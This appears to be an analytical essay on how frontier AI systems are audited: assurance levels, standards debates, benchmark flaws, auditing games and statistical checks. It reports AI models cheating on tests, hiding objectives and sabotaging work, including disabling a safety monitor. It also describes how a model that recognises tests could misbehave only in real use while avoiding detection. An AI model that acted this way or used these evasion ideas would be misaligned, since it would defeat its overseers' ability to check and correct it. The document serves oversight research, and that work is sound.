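| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
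| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, inspections of hardware and sites at short notice, several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks |

An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This could be true even if the system would help an attacker who knew better ways to ask. It also provides very little evidence about the company's other models.

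At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model on sale is the one the company tested. This can expose a company that reported only its best results. The auditor would probably miss a model the company had kept out of the records, much as the nuclear inspectors missed the uranium that Iraq never declared.

AAL-3 uses "compute accounting" to look for work a company hasn't declared. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, so auditors can compare what the company's chips could have done with the work it recorded. If declared training and services explain 92% of the chips' work, the auditors ask about the other 8%. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of calculation to look for missing plutonium. The method works only if the auditors know about all the chips, which is one reason AAL-4 adds hardware inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

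The example conclusion for AAL-4, the highest level, is that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that a company has kept to agreed restrictions on training models for dangerous tasks. This claim is narrow and backed by hard evidence, so the highest level is not the one that relies most on the auditor's judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that rival governments such as the United States and China might need such evidence to verify an agreement. An auditor would still have to use judgement to decide whether the restrictions are sufficient.

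In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

Some real evaluations are even shorter than AAL-1 envisages. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and narrowed the scope to fit, but ended up with only four days.

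A level mostly describes what the auditor could see and for how long. An outsider can confirm these things fairly easily, but a gullible auditor would still qualify for AAL-3 given enough access and time. If customers started to ask for "an AAL-2 audit", companies might look for the least demanding auditor who could supply one. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", so they want auditors to be free to choose their methods and widen the scope, and a body like the PCAOB to oversee them.

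Anthropic has also come to support having outsiders judge risk. In 2024 it argued that governments, companies and academics should try out testing schemes before deciding which standards to impose. By June 2026, according to the California committee, its chief executive wanted binding rules modelled on those in aviation, under which the government could block the release of an unsafe model. Anthropic's proposal would have an independent evaluator review a developer's risk report and state publicly whether it disagreed with the report's overall risk assessment.

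### The dispute over early standards

Supporters of fixed rules argue that readers need to be able to compare audit results. If every auditor invents new tests, a hospital choosing between two AI models can't tell whether the one with the better report is safer or was given easier tests. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that backed SB 813, wants a baseline for who can credibly evaluate AI and what the evaluations should measure.

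Rules are also easier to enforce. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models just for show. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators have so little bargaining power that companies "can almost dictate terms to them". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An evaluator could then refuse a four-day test by pointing to the law, as auditors after 1939 could refuse a client who asked them not to write to its customers.

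Published standards may also help new auditors enter the field. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, estimates that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme to increase that number. A new firm with no reputation could use accreditation to show clients its competence. But a large accounting firm can handle registration fees and paperwork more easily than a group of five specialists can, so the details of the requirements will affect who enters.

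Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. New York's experience only partly fits this warning. Many employers there seem to have done less than the minimum, but weak enforcement and employers' freedom to decide whether the law applied to them explain that at least as well as the fixed formula does.

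Others object that the science isn't ready. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. If a law fixed today's tests, auditors would have to keep running them even after researchers had found them uninformative. The Alliance for Secure AI shares this worry and praised SB 813 for leaving technical requirements out of the statute.

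The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, signed the letter saying that auditors need clear standards, but in 2026 both opposed a version of SB 813 that would have created a state commission to write them. The Chamber doubted that the commission's seven members could have the expertise for every use of AI, and TechNet feared that each state would define good practice differently. These views are consistent if established standards bodies write the standards instead. But the Chamber itself says those bodies take many years, and until they finish, audits would have no agreed standard or would not happen.

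Under Gao and Zhang's model, the large differences between AI models count against a strict minimum. But if Kokotajlo is right that evaluators have little bargaining power, that counts in favour of one.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by setting the conditions of an audit before they set its tests. Several evaluation groups have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions and has evaluators disclose the circumstances of their work, including conflicts of interest. It states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Because of AEF-1, the public knows that SecureBio had four. Anyone with the contract can check the number of days, and a law could require 20 without settling which biology tests SecureBio should run.

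## Checkable procedures for overseeing an AI system

SecureBio's biology tests examine a model rather than a company, which in one respect makes an evaluator's work much easier to check. A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone with a copy can ask it the same question a thousand times, each time from a fresh start. A second evaluator can also start with the model in exactly the same state as the first did, whereas auditors can't return a company to an earlier state. But outsiders seldom hold the file, so they usually have to trust the company that the copy they tested is the one it sells, unless secure hardware or a cryptographic proof can confirm it.

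Repeating a test can expose an evaluator who invented the result, but not a flaw in the test's design, which would mislead every evaluator in the same way.

### Automatic grading

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a fault that programmers had reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and writes its own fix. A computer then runs two sets of tests the model has not seen. One set checks that the fault is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works. The fix must pass every test. Anyone with the files can rerun the grading and should get the same result.

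The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to a 2024 review in which three software engineers screened each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

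In 49 of those, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem's description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three. The remaining seven had other flaws.

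Rerunning the grading would never have revealed any of this, because a good solution with the wrong function name fails every time. Engineers had to read each problem and judge whether its tests were fair. Engineers had tried to do that in 2024 too, but those in 2026 had the advantage of knowing that a strong model kept failing these particular problems. Auditing problems that a model failed can uncover tests that reject good work, but it is a poor way to find tests that accept bad work. The share of flawed problems is probably lower among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

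The problems and their solutions are public, so models can be trained on them. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they remembered. Each could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a setting from a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the description didn't mention it.

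If the other 418 problems are sound, a model that can't guess the hidden requirements should score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. A model that scored 90% would have solved at least 32 problems that it had little legitimate way to solve. A higher score near the top of the scale is therefore partly evidence that a model has seen the answers. Models could learn the answers because the test was public, which was also what let outsiders rerun it. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score.

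### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators also have to decide how to grade a model that cheats. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

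| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The differences are so large partly because there are few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model passes four of these five tasks but cheats on three of the four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those three tasks out and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate drops to half, so the choice of rule can change it a lot.

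Each rule suits a different question. An employer who wants honest work would count cheating as failure, although the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Somebody worried about hacking might count a clever exploit as a success, and a more alarming one than completing the task as intended. Anyone with METR's records could repeat all three calculations, but they would first have to accept METR's judgement of which attempts were cheating. METR also believes that the phrasing of its instructions can affect how often the model cheats.

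METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion relied on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

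METR published all three figures, so readers could at least see how much depended on METR's choice. A reader of the agreed-upon procedures report on contract prices would have seen only one result, either 26 exceptions or none, depending on the threshold the parties had chosen.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

SWE-bench's graders could start from a known repair. When nobody knows the answer, people have to follow the model's work to see whether it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines how training affects how easy that work is to follow. The researchers first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each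 solution became slower and less accurate.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried a prover-verifier game, an idea that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
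2. They train the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the mixture and train both models again from their starting points.

The aims are "completeness", which means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and "soundness", which means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. In an audit, a failure of soundness would be a missed defect. The sneaky role prepares the verifier for an auditee that has studied the test, which a fixed audit procedure usually can't do.

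By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover had become much more accurate than that model. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%, so making the work checkable reduced the number of correct answers by a quarter. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax".

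The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. When the two models were the same size, the prover remained accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the reason. If the effect is real, it resembles Nguyen's point about fellow experts, since work that satisfies an equal may still be hard for everyone else to follow.

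Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions must be checkable, because their model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee used one model to solve the problem and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained with a version of the older method got 22.3%.

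This is encouraging, but Kim and Lee used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that the older method may have done badly in their experiment because the model could not reason before writing its proof. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, so their use on unsolved problems depends on whether the skill transfers from the training problems.

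Checking a solution also doesn't tell people how the model reached it, as Kirchner and colleagues themselves point out. This hardly matters for a maths problem, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether a model has aims of its own. A translator supplies reasons that a checker will accept, much as an engineer might present a hunch as a routine sample.

### Searching for a hidden objective

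Researchers have tested audits by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it, because there is otherwise no known answer to check the audit against. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that grades its answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models have certain quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so.

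Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. The model had learned to hide its objective when it replied as an assistant, and Marks and colleagues describe getting around this by having it write the user's next message instead.

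The teams had no list of steps to follow, but other people could easily check what they found. If a team claims that the model adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, anyone with a copy of the model can ask for a hundred recipes and count how many do this. But this kind of check works only for problems that an investigator finds. A team that reports no hidden objective has nothing comparable to show, so a reader still has to judge how good the team was.

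The game is weak evidence about how much access investigators need. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a later game with a similar result, in which conversation alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Anthropic says that auditors also differ in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. In July 2025, it reported on an AI investigator that could replay the same game as often as researchers wanted. A single investigator found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their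 findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the investigator, so the rate might be lower on an unfamiliar model. Anthropic published the investigator's prompts and some sample transcripts, which let outsiders see how it worked but are not enough to repeat the audit.

### Can other people reproduce an automated audit?

Sheshadri and colleagues made their experiment much easier to repeat by releasing 56 models with planted behaviours, along with the investigator and the scoring method. There are 14 behaviours, which the models do not readily disclose. One kind of model flatters everybody, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The investigator, an AI model with a limited budget, questions the target and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another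 AI model decides whether any of the guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many different opening texts, which the target then continues outside its usual assistant role. Tools that look inside the target did worse, although Anthropic's earlier investigator had relied on them to find the objective in Marks's game. Success also depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that works on planted behaviours will find one that arose by accident in ordinary training.

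One tool gave the investigator summaries from Petri, a program that puts models through a standard set of scenarios. With this tool, the investigator's overall success rate fell to 30.9%. The summaries helped it identify models that agree with users who are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60. When the investigator read the summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. Pincus's questionnaire also made auditors worse at spotting fraud.

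Other researchers can rerun all of this and should get similar success rates, but the result of any single audit depends partly on luck. In one group of models, an investigator limited to conversation found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, there is a 72% chance that five attempts would all miss it. The animal-welfare behaviour usually takes only one attempt to find. Someone who reads that five automated audits found nothing doesn't know whether they were looking for a behaviour that is easy to find or one they would probably miss.

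The success rates also overstate how useful the guesses would be in a real audit, because the judge knew the right answer. An auditor would receive ten guesses and have to work out which, if any, was true, though they could at least test each one.

A separate experiment shows how much a person can add. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's audits of new models, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

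The automated report and average scores alone would have exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in the transcripts. The program had usually scored those transcripts correctly, but its summary left them out and they barely changed the averages. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. Bowman looked for the strangest transcripts and read them. In one transcript from the experiment, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor stopped the crashes by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

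Bowman used his judgement to choose what to read, but his evidence was hard information, since anyone who sees that transcript can confirm what the model did. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the whole audit, because Anthropic trained the sabotaging models on its own internal work. The case was also easy in one important respect, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide the sabotage.

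Even so, one of the saboteurs considered hiding its goal. When a fictional employee pressed it to release another model without permission, it refused, as a trustworthy model should. A test that recorded only its actions would have passed it. But its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. It also considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it more freedom to do damage later.

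### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, as Volkswagen's cars did. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from somebody with a real task.

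They report the result as an AUROC. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
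| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. If the trend has continued, their successors recognise tests more easily.

Even this measurement involves judgement. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind some programming tests, it almost never called them tests, but when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it called at least 89% of them tests. The questions that worked best for one model could work badly for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each. Whether other models mistook a real conversation for a test also depended on the style of the model that wrote it.

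Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether models notice one unprompted or act on it. They treat the result as an upper limit, but that assumes the models answered honestly, and a deceptive model might pretend not to recognise a test. They also cite several studies in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by altering internal activity linked to test recognition, which suggests that recognition can affect the results.

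Some invented figures show what this does to a clean result. Suppose that one model in five has a dangerous tendency. A test exposes 80% of the dangerous models that mistake it for real use, and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If no dangerous model recognises the test, a clean result lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 5%. If half of them recognise it and behave well, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 13.6%

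and if 90% do, it is 19.5%, so the test has told the reader almost nothing. A second evaluator who repeats the test on a copy of the model will get the same clean result.

More tests help, but less than they would against a fault that appears at random. If a model misbehaves in 1% of all conversations, 500 test conversations will almost certainly catch it. But a model could avoid detection without recognising every test, by misbehaving only in conversations it scored as very likely to be real. Suppose that its scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could keep its risk of being caught in 500 tests to 5% and still misbehave in about 2.4% of real conversations, compared with about 0.3% with an AUROC of 0.76. A modest improvement in recognition could therefore matter, although the exact percentages depend heavily on the shape of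 the curves, and Li and colleagues did not examine whether any model behaves like this.

Evaluators could make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. Researchers at OpenAI have proposed deleting the last reply in a real conversation and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way and could still detect the influence of the model that wrote the original, so the method may not remove every clue. Using real conversations also makes the test harder for others to check, because users' conversations are private. METR's access at Anthropic, for instance, excludes customer data.

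The faults METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol included cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found them partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such faults and so would probably have noticed worse ones. METR could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence.

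Visible faults would probably fall sharply whether training had made a model better behaved or better at hiding its faults, so an evaluator can't tell from the fall alone which has happened. METR says that traditional testing before release can't settle the matter and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. With that access, they could find out, for example, whether the developer had penalised the model for incriminating thoughts in its written reasoning. If so, the absence of such thoughts would be much less reassuring.

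## Ways to learn more and still let others check

If METR had deep access and found that a developer had penalised its model for incriminating thoughts, it could point to the line of code and the dates. Any other evaluator with the same access could confirm the finding in an afternoon. If METR searched for a month and found no such penalty, a second evaluator could confirm that METR had searched, but not that no penalty existed.

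Most audits share this asymmetry. Suppose an evaluator publishes five messages that get a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. Anyone can send the same messages to check. A sound chatbot would almost never give that reply, so it is very strong evidence of a flaw no matter who presents it, even if the evaluator started from a hunch or a tip, or a rival bank paid for the work. Auditors can therefore search however they like and lose little credibility, as long as the search ends in a step that others can repeat.

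A clean report has no such step, and its value depends on how likely the search was to find a defect, which the report's wording may not show. In the running example, a clean report lowered the chance of a defect from 20% to 5% when the search caught 80% of defects, but only to 19.1% when it caught 10%.

A post on Redwood Research's blog uses the term "reliability claim" for the assertion that an assessment would have caught a problem. Anthropic relied on one when it concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", though it was only moderately confident. METR's first Frontier Risk Report also relies on such claims. The post argues that current assessments are less reliable than developers suggest. Planting known faults, as in the auditing games, measures reliability imperfectly.

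Some flaws are also hard to demonstrate. The engineer who sensed that a team was hiding bad news had nothing to show until the logs turned up, and outsiders can't rerun a test on a model they can't access. A single demonstration doesn't show how common a fault is, so an evaluator who needed 10,000 attempts to get one bad reply should report the number of attempts.

### What a clean sample proves

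Random sampling lets an evaluator put a number on a clean result. If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that n independent random conversations contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is lower still if the model fails more often. After 300 conversations without a failure, statisticians can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The probability that the rate is below 1% is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

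As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean trials. An evaluator needs 300,000 clean trials to bring that limit down to one in 100,000. A company whose agents perform a million tasks a month might need a limit that low, because a failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a month.

The limit holds only if the trials are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten scenarios and made 30 slight variations of each, the model may treat all the variations of a scenario alike. The 300 trials are then closer to ten independent ones, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The grader also has to recognise failures. If it misses half of them, the limit for 300 trials doubles to about 2%.

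A sample with no failures can be almost worthless as evidence if the company chose it from several. If a model fails 1% of the time and a company runs 20 separate samples of 300 tests, there is a 63% chance that at least one sample will have no failures. If the company publishes only that sample, its report will be misleading even if every number in it is true.

Even a properly drawn sample covers only cases like those tested. An auditor who samples three hundred conversations from last month's customers learns little about what a determined hacker could get out of the model, or how it will behave after next month's update. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation. It reports a study in which models that reason a great deal about tests and graders (OpenAI calls this "metagaming") unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use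 than in comparable test cases. But models with better test scores tended to do better in real use too. A test can therefore help rank models even when the failure rate it measures, and any limit calculated from that rate, doesn't apply outside the test.

### Claims that an evaluator tries to disprove

An evaluator with limited time can learn more by looking for failures where they are most likely than by sampling at random. But readers then need another way to tell what a clean result covers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them.

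The developer supplies the claims and the evidence for them. The evaluator looks for evidence against each claim, choosing where to look within the agreed access, and reports publicly whether it disproved the claim, tried and failed to disprove it, or could not assess it. Readers at least know which claims the evaluator tried to disprove.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks any developer must be able to make confidently before it can safely continue. They concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors:

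1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. The company would detect reasoning that involved subversion.

Apollo is assessing versions of these claims in its pilot at OpenAI.

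The third claim is the easiest to disprove, since one transcript of an attempt would be enough, but it is also the hardest to support. If the company has two million transcripts of internal use, finding no attempts in a random sample of 300 would still be consistent with almost 20,000 attempts overall. The evaluator should therefore start with tasks where a model had something to gain, such as those in which it could edit its own monitoring software. Anyone with access to the transcript can confirm an attempt the evaluator finds there.

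An evaluator can test the fourth claim by planting incidents and counting how many the monitors catch. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI has tested its own monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. An outsider could add incidents that OpenAI's staff hadn't thought of. To test the first claim, the evaluator might look for a training task in which a model earned a higher reward by switching off a check, and show it to others.

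The second claim is harder to disprove because of the word "strong". An evaluator who gets a model to attempt subversion has refuted the claim, but one who fails must judge whether the evaluations were strong, and another expert may disagree.

This approach lets evaluators use their judgement in the search and still produce refutations that others can confirm. It is less useful when a claim survives, because readers still have to estimate how good the search was. If the evaluator publishes a list of what it tried, other experts can at least look for gaps.

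The approach works badly if the developer makes claims that nobody could disprove. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether outsiders could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with the claims. Only 21% (about 13) were directly verifiable, and ambiguity was among the main reasons the others were not. Embedded evaluators can see more than the public, but extra access won't help them disprove a claim that a model is "appropriately robust".

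A developer can also leave out the claim about the risk that worries people most. Apollo's fixed list of four claims limits this, but it covers only subversion, so a company could satisfy all four with a model that helps people make weapons.

Some third-party work leaves even more to the developer. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes "confirmatory" assessments, which examine how a developer carried out its own assessment. An evaluator limited to this could find that the developer had left out half its results, but might not be able to run a better test.

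The argument connecting a test to a claim can be wrong even when the test result is right. *Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the test's tasks are a good substitute for the real danger and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. According to the paper, many such assumptions can't currently be well justified. Once the developer has written them down, an evaluator can also try to disprove them. For example, if a developer assumes that a model that can't pass a particular biology exam can't help anyone make a pathogen, an evaluator can look for a model that fails the exam but can still help.

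### Random repeat audits

An evaluator could also report tests it never ran. A regulator can deter this by choosing some finished audits at random, paying someone else to repeat them, and punishing auditors whose reports were false. In Gujarat, auditors were paid less when repeat readings contradicted their reports.

Suppose that a false clean report brings an auditor $100,000 in fees and future work. The regulator repeats one audit in ten, and a repeat exposes 80% of lies, so the chance of getting caught is 8%. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

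0.08 × penalty > $100,000

The penalty must therefore exceed $1.25 million. If the regulator repeats only one audit in 20, it must exceed $2.5 million.

A small firm may not have that much to lose. If the firm is worth $400,000 and nobody can make its owners pay more, the chance of catching a lie has to be at least 25% to deter lying, which means repeating 31% of the firm's audits. For auditors who lie routinely, losing the right to work can be a better deterrent than a fine, because an auditor who lies in 20 audits has an 81% chance of being caught at least once.

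Large penalties also frighten honest auditors, because a repeat can contradict a truthful report. A chimney may be dirtier on the day of the second visit. If repeats wrongly contradict 5% of honest reports, an honest auditor has a 0.5% chance of the penalty in each audit. Only the difference between the two chances discourages lying, so the penalty has to exceed

$100,000 / (0.08 − 0.005) = $1.33 million

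and honest auditors face an expected cost of almost $7,000 an audit.

The penalty is impractical for matters of judgement. Suppose that two honest experts asked whether a company's safeguards are adequate disagree 40% of the time. An honest auditor then has a 4% chance of the penalty and a dishonest one has 8%. To deter lying, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million. At that level, its expected cost to an honest auditor is $100,000 an audit, as much as a dishonest one gains by lying. Repeat audits therefore work best for readings, counts and scores. They reduce how much readers have to trust the auditor, but the second auditor will miss whatever the test can't find, just as a second laboratory running the same test would have missed the cheating in Volkswagen's cars.

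A regulator can still learn something by having two teams investigate freely, if it compares their findings instead of punishing disagreement. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in an AI system and another, working separately, finds 10, with 6 flaws on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

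When two teams search for flaws separately, a third party can confirm each flaw they list, and the overlap between the lists gives readers some evidence of how many flaws both teams missed. But an estimate based on this overlap assumes that the teams work independently and that no flaw is much harder to find than the others. Two teams with the same training will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, which makes the estimate too low. If neither team finds any flaws, there is no overlap from which to estimate how many remain.

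### Tests fixed in advance and revealed later

An auditor can keep a test secret until the audit is over and still prove afterwards that nobody changed it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string or to recover a file from its string.

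The auditor writes the questions, grading rules and pass mark in a file and publishes the file's hash before running the test. The auditor reports the result and later releases the file, so anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches the published one, the auditor did not make the questions easier or change the pass mark after seeing the answers.

If a hashed file has few possible contents, someone can work out what it contains by hashing every possibility. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor picks every 40th invoice, so there are only 40 possible starting points. A company that saw a hash of the starting point could instantly calculate all 40 hashes and learn which invoices to prepare. The auditor prevents this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and revealing the string when it reveals the file.

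Hashes can also assure both parties that a sample is random. The auditor and the company each choose a number from 1 to 40, add a random string and publish the hash. Once both hashes are public, they reveal their numbers and add them together, subtracting 40 if the total is above 40. The result is the starting point, which neither could control because each had to choose before seeing the other's number. Someone who doesn't like the total could refuse to reveal their number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed audit.

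An auditor who commits to a test by publishing its hash can still cheat. An auditor could publish hashes of 20 different tests and later reveal only the one the company passed, so a public register should allow one hash per audit or require the auditor to reveal them all. The auditor could also leak the questions to the company, and checking the hash would not reveal the leak.

This design removes much of the conflict between surprising the auditee and letting outsiders inspect the test. But outsiders have to wait, and may discover only after a model's release that the questions were too easy.

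### Secure hardware

A developer can use the same calculation to commit to a model. It publishes the hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If it later swaps in a safer version, that version's hash won't match the published one. But readers also need to know that the evaluator tested those weights. The developer doesn't want to share the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to share the questions.

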